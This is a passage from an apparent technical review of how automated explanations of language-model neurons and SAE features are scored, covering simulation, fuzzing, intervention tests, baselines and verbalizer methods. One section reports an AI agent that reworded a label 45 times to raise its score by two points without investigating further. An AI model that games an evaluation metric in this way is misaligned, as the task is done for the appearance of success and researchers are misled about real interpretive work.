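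Simulation, detection and fuzzing all test whether a label describes the text that activates a unit. *Intervention scoring*, which Paulo and colleagues introduced, tests whether the label describes what the unit does to the output. The target model continues a prompt twice, once normally and once while researchers change the unit's activation. The scorer reads each continuation, and the score measures how much more probable the label becomes after the altered one:

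S = average of [ log p(z | altered text) − log p(z | normal text) ]

Here z is the label and p(z | text) is the probability the scorer assigns it given the text. If the label's probability rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 on every prompt, S is log 10, or about 2.3. A very strong intervention could make the model repeat one word forever, which would be easy to label. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions of equal strength, measured by how much they shift the model's next-token probabilities.

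This method suits units like the feature that scored only 0.6 on detection but makes the model produce words related to reputation. Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing and intervention scores, so features whose inputs were harder to describe tended to have effects that were slightly easier to describe. A low fuzzing score may just mean that the label describes the unit's inputs when it should describe its effects.

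### Agreement with people

Because GPT-4 both wrote and scored the labels in Bills and colleagues' 2023 study, a label could in principle have contained a code that worked for GPT-4 but meant nothing to a person. OpenAI had contractors write their own labels and evaluate GPT-4's. According to Atkinson and Feucht, people preferred the labels with higher simulation scores, although GPT-4 was still worse than people at simulating neurons. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 wrote worse labels than humans did. These results are reassuring about the possibility of a hidden code, but they involve a model that is now long out of date.

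Paulo and colleagues compared automatic scores with human ratings in more detail. People read a passage and a label and chose one of four verdicts, from "Explanation not related to the text" to "Explanation describes the activation of the tokens". The study covered 81 labels and 700 passages, and each label's rating was an average over at least five passages. Fuzzing had the highest Spearman correlation with these ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. Two scores that need less compute did much worse. One of them, based on the numerical similarity between a label and a passage, had a correlation of 0.32.

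The three main scores thus did about twice as well as the best metric in Novikova and colleagues' study, partly because they are better measures, comparing a label with real activations instead of one person's choice of words. But the comparison overstates their advantage. Averaging over several passages removes some of the noise in people's ratings, whereas Novikova and colleagues had three ratings of each text. BLEU also looked worst where most of the texts were good, and a correlation computed over good and bad labels together could hide the same weakness in the three scores.

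*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared scores with a human test that involves no label. A person sees five short passages, four of which activate a feature, and must pick out the one that doesn't. Someone who can do this has grasped what the feature responds to, even if they can't put it into words. Across 56 features, people were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same task, its accuracy on each feature had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with people's.

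That is closer agreement than Paulo and colleagues found for any score that depends on labels, but in their study people and the scorer were not doing exactly the same task. The evidence is also fairly thin, because Paulo and Belrose did the human part themselves, on features from a very small target model, and people saw only 10 to 20 sets of passages per feature. On a smaller set of 40 features, two people's results correlated at 0.87 with each other, and Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's.

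Both comparisons are made across units, which limits what they can show about labels. If five of ten units respond to a single word and the other five to a mix of unrelated things, almost any sensible label for the first five will get good scores and ratings, and almost any label for the others will get bad ones. The correlation between scores and ratings would be high even if the score could never pick the better of two labels for the same unit. Novikova and colleagues tested whether metrics could make that kind of choice between two texts written from the same facts, and most did no better than chance. The closest equivalent for unit labels is the preference result from 2023.

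An auditor who relies on the label of one feature is in a similar position to someone judging a single sentence, the task on which NLG metrics were weakest. Someone comparing two labelling methods can average over thousands of labels, much as an NLG researcher can average over many sentences to compare two systems.

More recent studies report close agreement, but the tasks they give people differ. In *RouterInterp* (2026), which explains the specialised sub-networks ("experts") inside OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, two people did the same task as the scorer, each judging 150 passages against the explanations. The scorer agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other. This is good evidence that the scorer applies an explanation roughly as a person would.

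In *From Input to Output* (2026), two interpretability researchers rated how plausible the explanations of 40 SAE features were, without seeing the automatic scores. Their ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.865 with each other, and the automatic score matched each researcher's pass-or-fail verdicts on more than 92% of the features. This agreement is impressive, but the researchers rated only plausibility. Agreement would be just as high if the score and the researchers both passed the same explanations that sounded sensible but were wrong.

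### When experts' labels score badly

In 2026, Parkhamchuk and Payne found that labels written by experts scored poorly, although they ought to score well if people's judgment is the standard. They compared the average scores of labels from three sources over 27 SAE features from Google's Gemma 2 2B. The first source was Delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released. The second was a language-model agent that could test its hypotheses on new text and change a feature's activation to see the effect. The third was a group of human interpretability researchers, who could run similar experiments on Neuronpedia.

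| Source of labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Similarity of label to passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |

The experts had the best overall score on only one of the 27 features. Since guessing gives about 50% on detection, their labels appear to have been nearly useless to the scorer.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also found that an automated pipeline beat people at explaining and simulating units in image SAEs, though the comparison of explanations covered only two units. In 2023, GPT-4's labels were worse than human ones, but Paulo and colleagues later found that labels by Llama and Claude scored about the same as a person's. Either language models have become much better than experts at describing units, or they have become better at writing labels that suit the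 scorer.

Parkhamchuk and Payne favour the view that the score is at fault. They think the experts' labels were harder for the scorer to apply because they were written to meet five criteria, which included covering edge cases and stating any effect on the output. For a feature that responds to "so far", Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label, which also mentioned "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%.

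That gap probably arose because the scorer misapplied the expert's longer label. Delphi's score shows that looking for "so far" was enough to sort nearly all the test passages correctly, and the expert's label also includes "so far". The additional phrases could lower the score only if they appeared in many of the passages that don't activate the feature, which is unlikely if those passages were a random sample. A careful reader should therefore have scored about as well with either label.

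Another feature shows a different fault in the score. The expert wrote that it "anticipates the next token being related to applications", and this label scored 55% on detection, against 85.5% for Delphi's description of the input. To use the expert's label, the scorer would have to guess what Gemma was about to predict at each point in a passage. Detection is the wrong test for a claim about output, and intervention scoring would be fairer. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are of this kind. Their agent had the tools to discover such effects but rarely used them because doing so didn't raise its score.

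The agent's behaviour is further evidence against the score. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised its instructions, its labels came to resemble Delphi's. On one feature, it reworded a label 45 times to gain two percentage points and did no further investigation. A simple script beat both the agent and Delphi by trying several labelling strategies and keeping whichever scored highest. Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the automatic labels and scored all of them, which may have favoured labels in its own style.

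The labels may still be to blame. The authors' claim that the experts' labels are better depends largely on criteria they chose themselves. One expert label, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% on detection. An uninformative label should score about 50%, so this one pointed the scorer towards the wrong passages. The authors say the label was accurate when they tested it by hand, but a hand-picked test is weaker evidence than a random sample of passages. Even a true label isn't useful if a reader can't apply it. If an expert adds so many qualifications that the scorer misapplies the label, an auditor may misapply it too.

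Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest that many features have no clean description, which limits how well any method can score. Weak activations, which make up more than 98% of the total, look much noisier than strong ones. Such a limit could explain why the agent and Delphi tied, but not why the experts scored so far below them. Even on the five features that respond mostly to a single token, which ought to have a clean description, the experts' labels averaged 70% over the three scores, while Delphi's averaged 89.5%.

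Having people do the scorer's job with the same labels would be a direct way to decide between the two readings. *RouterInterp* shows that this is practical, and so does *SAEExplainer* (2026), in which three people used labels to pick which of two similar texts activated a feature. With the best labelling method, they were right on an average of 43.67 features out of 50. If people sorted passages as well with the experts' labels as with Delphi's, the scorer would be at fault. They almost certainly would for the "so far" feature, but the result is much harder to guess for the label about nonstandard grammatical words.

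## Whether a score depends on the explanation

Suppose a unit label scores 0.84 on a test where guessing scores 0.5. The score is evidence about the label only if a worse label, or no label, would have scored lower. This needs checking, because the highest positive correlation in Novikova and colleagues' study came from a metric that only counted words per sentence.

Some widely used scores barely change when a researcher makes a label worse by broadening or narrowing it, swapping it for another unit's label, or leaving it out.

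### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, start with a toy example. There are six pictures, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron responds to pets, so it is active on the first three. Three common measures compare the pictures that fit a label with the pictures that activate the neuron:

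- *Recall* is the share of the activating pictures that fit the label.
- *Precision* is the share of the pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron.
- *Intersection over union* (IoU) is the number of pictures that do both, divided by the number that do at least one.

Three of the six pictures activate the neuron. The label "dog" fits two of those three and no others, so its recall is 2/3, its precision is 2/2 and its IoU is 2/3. "Animal" fits all six pictures, so its recall is 3/3, its precision is 3/6 and its IoU is 3/6.

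| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the correct label is "pet", recall gives "animal" the same score as "pet", and precision does the same for "dog" and "cat". Only IoU gives "pet" a higher score than any other label.

A common way to check a label is to show people the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and ask whether the label fits them. The score is the fraction of these inputs that fit the label, which is recall. The label "text" would therefore get a perfect score for every neuron in a language model. Hiring more raters wouldn't help, because they still wouldn't see the inputs that fit the label but don't activate the unit.

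Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two general tests. Both start with a unit's correct label and mark each input 1 if the label fits it and 0 if it doesn't. The *missing-labels test* changes about half of the 1s to 0s at random, to imitate an overly narrow label. The *extra-labels test* changes 0s to 1s at random until there are about twice as many 1s, to imitate an overly broad label. A good metric should give a lower score in both cases. To pass, a metric's score had to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units. This had to hold for both real neurons in vision and language models and simulated neurons that matched their labels perfectly.

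Only five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall never fell in the extra-labels test, and precision fell for fewer than half of the real neurons in the missing-labels test.

Most of the failures happened because units are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active in 10 passages out of 10,000, and its label fits those 10 and 10 others. The label's precision is 0.5, because the feature is active in only half of the passages the label fits. But its accuracy is 9,990/10,000, or 0.999, because it correctly excludes 9,980 passages where the feature is inactive. SAE features are often at least this rare.

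Giving the two kinds of passage equal weight doesn't solve the problem. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of a scorer's accuracy on activating inputs and on non-activating ones, also failed the extra-labels test. The score fell for only 54% of the real neurons. Detection has the same weakness if its non-activating passages are a random sample. In the example above, 100 such passages would contain, on average, 0.1 that the label wrongly fits, so about nine tests in ten would miss the error.

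The choice of passages can also make a good metric unreliable. Correlation passes both tests on a random sample of inputs, where it fell for 99.9% of real neurons in the extra-labels test. But the usual simulation test mixes strongly activating passages with random ones, and on that kind of sample it fell for only 60%. The sample contains so many activating passages that correlation behaves more like recall.

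Oikarinen and colleagues also ran a check on neurons whose function they already knew, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier. They scored correct and incorrect labels for each neuron and measured how reliably the correct ones ranked above the incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Ordinary correlation did best, at 0.88. Correlation on the mixed sample reached 0.66, about the same as recall.

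### Errors in GPT-4's neuron labels

Simulation scores can miss a lot. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the labels that GPT-4 wrote for GPT-2 XL's neurons in Bills and colleagues' study. All 300 had simulation scores of at least 0.8, which put them in the top 0.6%.

The researchers tested for both kinds of error. For each label, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit it, put each one in a sentence, and checked whether the neuron was active. They also searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each passage fit the label.

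The labels had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50, for an F1 score of 0.56. In other words, the neurons were inactive on about a third of the text that fit their labels, and half of the text that activated them didn't fit. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also on a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

As a control, Huang and colleagues paired the labels with randomly chosen neurons, and the F1 score fell to 0.00. So the labels contain information about their neurons, and the test can detect a wrong label. The simulation score did not help identify the better labels among the 300. Its correlation with the F1 score was −0.1, partly because all 300 had simulation scores in the narrow range from 0.8 to 1.

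As the label "the word 'stop'" showed, simulation tests can miss a label that is too broad. To see how often, consider a neuron that is active only on "2000" and has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The test used ten passages, five that activated the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. If a share n of all passages contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the random five does is

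1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the label can get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

A control can also change what a good score means. Huang and colleagues tested whether a label described a group of neurons with similar labels. They trained a simple classifier to predict from the group's activations whether a text fit the label. With 16 neurons, the F1 score rose to 0.73, but with 16 randomly chosen neurons it was 0.69, so the classifier did nearly as well when the labels weren't used to choose the neurons. The lower score of 0.56 is much stronger evidence for the labels, because the control for it was zero.

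Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons affect the model's output in the way their labels suggest. If some neurons represent the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is", then replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. They ran such tests on neurons whose labels mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their labels worked about as well as choosing them at random, though labels about numbers did somewhat better. Choosing the neurons that were most active on the relevant words worked far better than choosing by label or at random, so some neurons did affect the output, but the labels did not identify them well.

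This is a demanding test for labels that GPT-4 wrote from activating text alone, because they were not meant to describe effects on the output. But it is the right test for anyone who wants to use a label to decide which part of a model to edit.

### Four measures instead of one

A label can fail in several ways, and a single score doesn't show which. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) measures four properties separately, using a language model to write and rate the test passages.

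- *Clarity* tests whether someone could use the label to write text that activates the unit. The language model writes passages that fit the label, and the score measures how well the unit's activations separate them from random passages.
- *Responsiveness* asks the same question of natural text. The language model rates real passages on how well they fit the label, and the score measures how much more strongly the unit responds to those that do.
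- *Purity* uses the same rated passages to measure whether strong activations occur only on text that fits.
- *Faithfulness* has a narrower sense here than usual. It measures whether changing the unit's activation makes the model write more text that fits the label.

The first two use the formula |2P − 1|, where P is the probability that a passage fitting the label activates the unit more than one that doesn't. If P is 0.5, the unit can't tell the two kinds of passage apart, and the score is 0. The formula for faithfulness is

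F = (R_max − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

where R₀ is the share of continuations that fit the label when the unit is switched off, and R_max is the largest share the researchers could produce by changing its activation. If R_max is below R₀, the score is 0. If changing the unit raises the share from 2% to 20%, F is 0.18/0.98, or about 0.18.

One feature responds to the phrase "under someone's belt", but its label is just "belt". Its responsiveness and purity are high because the natural passages that activate it contain the word, but its clarity is low because a language model asked to write about belts will mostly write about clothing. Clarity therefore detects a label that is too broad even when the sampled passages contain no counterexample.

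Puri and colleagues applied these measures to labels for Llama 3.1 8B's neurons that an earlier project had produced by optimising for simulation scores. The 10% of labels with the best simulation scores were only slightly better than the rest on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. A label can score well on simulation even if it describes only one of several unrelated things that the neuron responds to.

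Faithfulness scores were low everywhere. With the researchers' own labels, the average was about 0.01 for neurons in Gemma 2 2B and 0.17 for SAE features of the same model. Units with low scores may still have an effect, because the measure misses any unit that suppresses a concept and the labels came from text that activates the units. Puri and colleagues also tried labels based on the words a feature makes more likely. In that comparison, these labels had higher average faithfulness than their usual ones (0.29 versus 0.21) but lower average clarity (0.38 versus 0.57).

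### Scoring without reading the label

The *explanation-free baseline* is the best score that a rule can get on the same test items without the label. It can be high if the software that builds the items leaves clues to the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* looks for such clues in public test sets, including the fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia stores for features of GPT-2 small.

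A typical test has 20 passages that activate the feature and five that don't. The software marks the tokens for the scorer to judge.

1. In an activating passage, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's highest.
2. It counts all the tokens with any activation at all in the activating passages, takes the average per passage and rounds up. Call this number n.
3. In each non-activating passage, it marks n tokens chosen by a random-number generator.

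Step 2 counts weak activations that step 1 leaves out. Suppose the activations in one passage are 9, 4, 1 and 0.5, with zeros elsewhere. Four tokens are active, but step 1 marks only the first two because the others are below 30% of 9. If the other activating passages are similar, n is 4, and every non-activating passage has four marks. One can then answer "no" for passages with four marks and "yes" for the rest, without using the label or the text.

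Non-activating passages had 3.6 marks on average, and activating passages had 1.9. Across 500 features, the counting rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

The rule has an unfair advantage because it uses n, which the software calculates from the true activations. A similar rule answers "no" to the passages with the most marks in the test, without using n. This second rule scored 0.902 on another 500 features, where the language models scored 0.844. On a small set of tests for Gemma 2 2B, it wasn't clearly better than the language models.

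Simulation tests can also contain clues that allow a good score without the explanation. Neuronpedia's stored passages for GPT-2 small are 17 tokens long, and in 91% of the activating ones the strongest activation is on the ninth token. A rule that always predicts activity only on the middle token gets an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations. In another experiment, a small model trained and tested on these passages without any labels scored 83% as well at predicting activations as the same model did with labels.

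On OpenAI's test sets, a predictor can raise its score just by distinguishing the strongly activating passages from the random ones. A predictor that assigns every token its passage's true average activation gives no information about which words matter. Yet over 400 neurons, its average correlation was 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations with labels. This predictor can't be used in practice because it needs the true averages, but it shows that a moderate simulation score may reflect only which passages activate the neuron. A good label can legitimately raise the score by helping to identify those passages.

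*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* therefore proposes a criterion with two parts. If B is the explanation-free baseline, a score is evidence about the label only if

score with the real label > B, and score with a shuffled label ≤ B

A *shuffled* label is another unit's label. The first part excludes scores that a simple rule could match. The second part checks that a scorer beats the baseline because of this particular label. A score of 0.838 on the stored fuzzing tests fails the first part.

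Failing doesn't mean that the language models were counting marks. The paper checks this with rebuilt tests in which both kinds of passage have marks in the same pattern. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, no better than guessing, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001, so that model had evidently been doing something other than counting. Gemini 2.0 Flash may have relied partly on position, since it accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when their middle token was unmarked. Those passages could also be harder to judge, although Llama showed almost no such difference on them.

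The paper also includes a test that largely meets the criterion. It used 64-token windows of ordinary web text for 49 features, with the strongest activation placed at a random position, so the middle-token rule scored only 0.003. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Its predictions had an average correlation with the true activations of 0.331 when it was given the real label and 0.013 when it was given a shuffled one. An open model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.194 and 0.019, so both scorers clearly use the labels.

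Some of Jev's score could still come from identifying which windows activate the feature. A predictor given the true average for each window scored 0.166 on this test, and Jev's lead over it wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But most of Jev's score came from ranking tokens within a window, which the predictor can't do.

Jev had scored higher on the stored passages, at 0.478, but that was weaker evidence for the labels because the middle-token rule scored 0.720 on the same passages. The drop to 0.331 seems to come from the longer windows, because centring the passages made almost no difference to Jev's score in a separate experiment.

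These results don't show that published rankings of features or methods are wrong, because a clue that raises every score by the same amount doesn't change their order. Jev's scores on the stored passages and the natural windows had a Spearman correlation of 0.732, and a preregistered test didn't find that the clue had changed the ranking, though the test may have been too weak to find such an effect. Rescoring one published comparison between two SAEs without the marking clue changed the gap between them by only 0.004. However, a score such as 0.84 should not be treated as impressive in itself. The paper recommends publishing the best explanation-free rule's score next to it.

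### Features of networks that have learned nothing

Shuffling labels tests whether a score depends on the label. It can't show that the unit represents anything the target model has learned, because a label can correctly describe a feature of a network with random weights. Researchers can check for this by labelling and scoring such a network in the same way.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with the Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on versions with random weights, then labelled and scored 100 features from each SAE. The fuzzing scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored noticeably lower in the smallest.

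The researchers also ran a control that should fail, in which they replaced every token entering the trained model with fresh random noise, so that the same word never looked the same twice. Fuzzing scores fell to near chance. The scores for random networks therefore depend on something real, probably the input itself. Random weights scramble the numbers for the word "retreat" in much the same way each time, so an SAE can still find a feature that responds to that word.

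Heap and colleagues measured how many distinct tokens each feature responded to. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract things. In the random networks, features responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. The fuzzing score didn't reflect this difference. The researchers claim that a high average score can't show that SAEs find anything of value in trained models, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing of value there.

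*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained target model, Gemma 2 2B, and randomized parts of the SAE instead. An SAE's encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder gives each feature a direction to add when rebuilding the activation. In one version, the decoder's directions started at random values and had to stay close to them. The labels for its features averaged 0.88 on a detection test, compared with 0.90 for a normally trained SAE.

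The restricted SAE is less random than it sounds. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to learn a good deal. The encoder was also free to learn. It determines which passages activate a feature, and a detection test measures only that. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder at random values instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. Detection scores do seem to respond when the activation patterns themselves are random, but they are very weak evidence of whether the SAE has found the right directions.

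The researchers tested that second question on artificial data whose true features they knew. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while accounting for about 71% of the variance in the data. The researchers describe these results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a rejection of SAEs.

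### Scores that change with the pipeline

A score should change when the label's meaning changes and stay much the same when something irrelevant changes. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tests the second requirement on SAE features from Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B. It varies the collection of text, the random draw of activating passages, the model that writes the labels, and the wording of each label. It also compares three SAE designs.

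The SAE design mattered much less than the other choices. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, and the SAE design for less than 7%. The design mattered most for detection on Apertus, where it accounted for 11% of the variance, but the choice of text accounted for 50%. A difference of a few points between two SAEs may therefore be due to the passages used to score them.

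To measure stability, the researchers used the *intraclass correlation*:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much a single feature's score changes from run to run. An ICC of 1 means each feature keeps its score across runs, while an ICC near 0 means a feature's score in one run barely predicts its score in the next. Each cell gives the value for Pythia, then for Apertus.

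| Score | New draw of passages | Reworded label |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.86, 0.93 |
| Detection | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.82, 0.93 |
| Fuzzing | 0.35, 0.16 | 0.24, 0.27 |
| Purity | −0.01, −0.08 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Averaging over all features hides this instability. Across four collections of text, average detection scores on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. But for every score except fuzzing, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with those in another about as much as two random lists would. If an auditor picks a feature because its label scored well, that high score may be due to chance.

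Some of the variation is legitimate, since a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia and on GitHub. But rankings were also unstable between two collections of general web text, which this kind of difference in content doesn't explain.

Simulation and detection do well when only the wording changes, which suggests that they depend on a label's meaning. Fuzzing does badly, even though it had the highest correlation with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' study. This may be because the ICC depends on how much scores differ between features. If most features have similar fuzzing scores, even small changes will produce a low ICC. The study also used a single scorer, Gemini Flash, and at most 267 features per condition, so the exact values may not hold elsewhere.

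The researchers recommend repeating an evaluation on several random draws and treating its scores as unreliable if the ICC is below 0.5. This takes little effort and would reveal scores that depend on a lucky draw, but it can't detect a clue that is present in every draw. If the software always puts more marks on the non-activating passages, a rule that counts marks will score well every time.

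## Whether an explanation says more than the input does

A verbalizer's explanation-free baseline is a language model that gets the input text and the question but no activation. If the baseline answers as well as the verbalizer, an auditor could have read the text instead of using the activation.

Auditors hope to get *privileged information* from a verbalizer, meaning information in the target model's internals that nobody can get from the input or from prompting the model. Li and colleagues borrow the term from philosophy, where it applies to knowledge of those states of an agent that an observer can't see directly.

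Suppose the target model processes "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and a verbalizer given the activations answers that this person comes from Pakistan. The target may well represent him as Pakistani. But the verbalizer could also have recovered the name from the activations (*text inversion*) and then guessed the country from its own knowledge of where the name is common, which anyone with the text could do.

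### Tasks that need only the text

Li and colleagues checked whether the tests in earlier work could tell these possibilities apart. They used six tasks from the papers on Patchscopes and LatentQA. In each, the target model processes a text that mentions something, and the verbalizer has to supply a fact about it:

- the currency of a country
- the country a dish comes from
- an athlete's sport
- an athlete's position
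- the company behind a product
- the constellation a star belongs to

The verbalizer and the target were copies of the same model, either Llama 3.1 8B or Ministral 8B. The text-only baseline was another copy, which received the text and the question as an ordinary prompt. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens.

| Average accuracy over six tasks | Llama | Ministral |
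|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The results varied by task. With Llama, LatentQA did better than the text-only baseline on athletes' sports (0.84 versus 0.76) but worse on the origins of dishes (0.45 versus 0.58). The 20-token limit probably favoured LatentQA, which is trained to answer briefly, while an ordinary chat model may reach the limit before it gives the answer. The Patchscopes figures are uncertain, because its average on Llama rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when Li and colleagues ran their released code in sequence instead of in parallel, though this was still well below the baseline.

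Because the baseline is a copy of the target, running it amounts to prompting the target, so whatever it gets right is by definition not privileged. The verbalizer never receives the text, so it must get the athlete's name from the activations. A high score on these tasks shows that the activations still contain the name, but it can't show that they contain anything else.

### Rebuilding the input from activations

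Text inversion can explain a verbalizer's answers only if the activations contain enough of the text. Li and colleagues tested this by training a model on 8.8 million passages to reproduce a passage from its activations at layer 15. With the activations of every token, which LatentQA uses, the reconstructions were nearly perfect, with a BLEU score of 0.95. With only the last token's activation, which Patchscopes uses, the best score was 0.13. These reconstructions kept the sentence structure but often lost the details. For example, "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

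The researchers then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary copy of Llama and asked it the same questions. With reconstructions from all the activations, Llama averaged 0.64, the same as LatentQA. With reconstructions from a single activation, it averaged about 0.31, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes. Patchscopes had an advantage in that comparison because it inserts the activation at each of the verbalizer's 32 layers in turn, and Li and colleagues counted it as correct if any of the 32 outputs contained the answer. With one source layer and one attempt, Patchscopes averaged about 0.10.

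More recently, *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) used inversion as a method in its own right. It trained a model to rebuild a text of up to 64 tokens from the text's last activation. A separate model then answered questions from the rebuilt text alone. This design lets a person inspect the rebuilt text before the second model infers anything from it. When one verbalizer does both steps at once, it is hard to tell how much of its answer comes from the activation and how much from its training.

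On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, this method scored 0.61, compared with 0.48 for LatentQA and 0.42 for an activation oracle. Part of the lead may come from a training stage that rewarded reconstructions the grading model scored highly. Before that stage, the method scored 0.46. Still, a method that only reconstructs the input beat two verbalizers meant to interpret activations. This was possible because the correct answers came from the source text. Such a test gives a verbalizer no credit for reporting something the target model inferred but the text doesn't contain.

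### When the two models know different facts

Li and colleagues built a dataset, PersonaQA, to separate the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's. They invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They fine-tuned the target on about 36,000 biographies and interviews of these people, then gave it only "My name is" and a name. The verbalizer, which had not seen the biographies, had to supply the six facts.

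The dataset had three versions. In the original, the facts fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled version, the researchers redistributed the facts, so Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. The third version is entirely invented, with people such as Gravos Brixuna of Veloria, whose favourite sport is Zephyrball. The table gives the average accuracy over the six facts with Llama.

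| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LatentQA's score fell almost to zero when the name was no longer a clue, although on the original version it scored twice as high as the baseline and so seemed to be reading the target's knowledge. Patchscopes kept some accuracy on sports and board games in the shuffled version, probably because it had 32 attempts at a short list of popular answers. An ordinary Llama with 32 attempts and no activations did nearly as well on both.

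Li and colleagues also scored the answers about the shuffled target against the original facts, which this target had never learned. LatentQA gave the original country for 94% of the people and the country the target had learned for 3%. An auditor relying on LatentQA would have reported that the target had learned that Aziz is Pakistani, when it had learned that he is French.

The researchers conclude that verbalizers often report their own knowledge instead of the target's. That is the most likely reading, but "Pakistan" could also have come from the target's activations. The target began as an ordinary Llama, and fine-tuning may not have erased its association between the name and Pakistan. If the activations still contained that association, the verbalizer correctly reported something in them, though not what the target had learned about this person.

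The zeros on the fantasy version are also open to question. The target had learned these facts, since it completed sentences about them with 50% to 92% accuracy, depending on the attribute. But a model can learn a fact without representing it every time it processes a name. On a larger fantasy dataset with at most ten possible answers per attribute, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the facts from the target's activations. The classifier was right about 25% of the time, so the activations contained some of this information but little that was easy to extract. The fantasy version also requires the verbalizer to produce words like "Zephyrball" that it has never encountered.

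Li and colleagues got clearer evidence by reversing the mismatch. They taught the fantasy facts to the verbalizer and used a target that had never learned them. A verbalizer that reported only information from the target should have scored zero, but LatentQA averaged 0.27 and Patchscopes 0.37. Guessing explains some of these scores, because the verbalizer had learned the short list of possible answers. But it was still giving specific facts about people the target had learned nothing about.

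All of these experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters, and the LatentQA verbalizers had narrower training than activation oracles.

### Recovering knowledge that fine-tuning added

Karvonen and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with activation oracles. They built their own shuffled PersonaQA, with 100 people and 500 texts about each, and fine-tuned several models on it. The oracles had trained only on activations from the models before this fine-tuning. For the open models, accuracy was about 5% with an untrained verbalizer and about 14% with the full oracle. For Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%, but the mix of training data made no clear difference.

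This experiment has several of the controls it needs. The prompt contains only a name, shuffling makes the name a poor clue, and the oracle never trained on the biographies. An untrained verbalizer, which is in effect Patchscopes, provides a baseline. But Karvonen and colleagues report no text-only baseline and no test on activations from the original model, which never learned the facts.

Those omissions matter because shuffling doesn't change how common each answer is. If 12 of the 100 people like football, an oracle that always answers "football" is right 12% of the time on that question. The untrained verbalizer's 5% doesn't show how much guessing contributes, since that verbalizer may simply be bad at answering questions. Running the oracle on the original model would show how much of the 14% comes from lucky guesses.

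There is also no linear probe, a simple classifier that would indicate how much information the activations contain. Karvonen and colleagues explain that many answers applied to only three to five people, too few to train one. They also found that the target models' knowledge was brittle. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open questions correctly but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where guessing gets 50%. On the yes-or-no questions, the oracles for Llama and Qwen did better than the fine-tuned models themselves, which is hard to explain unless the oracles were extracting some information from the activations.

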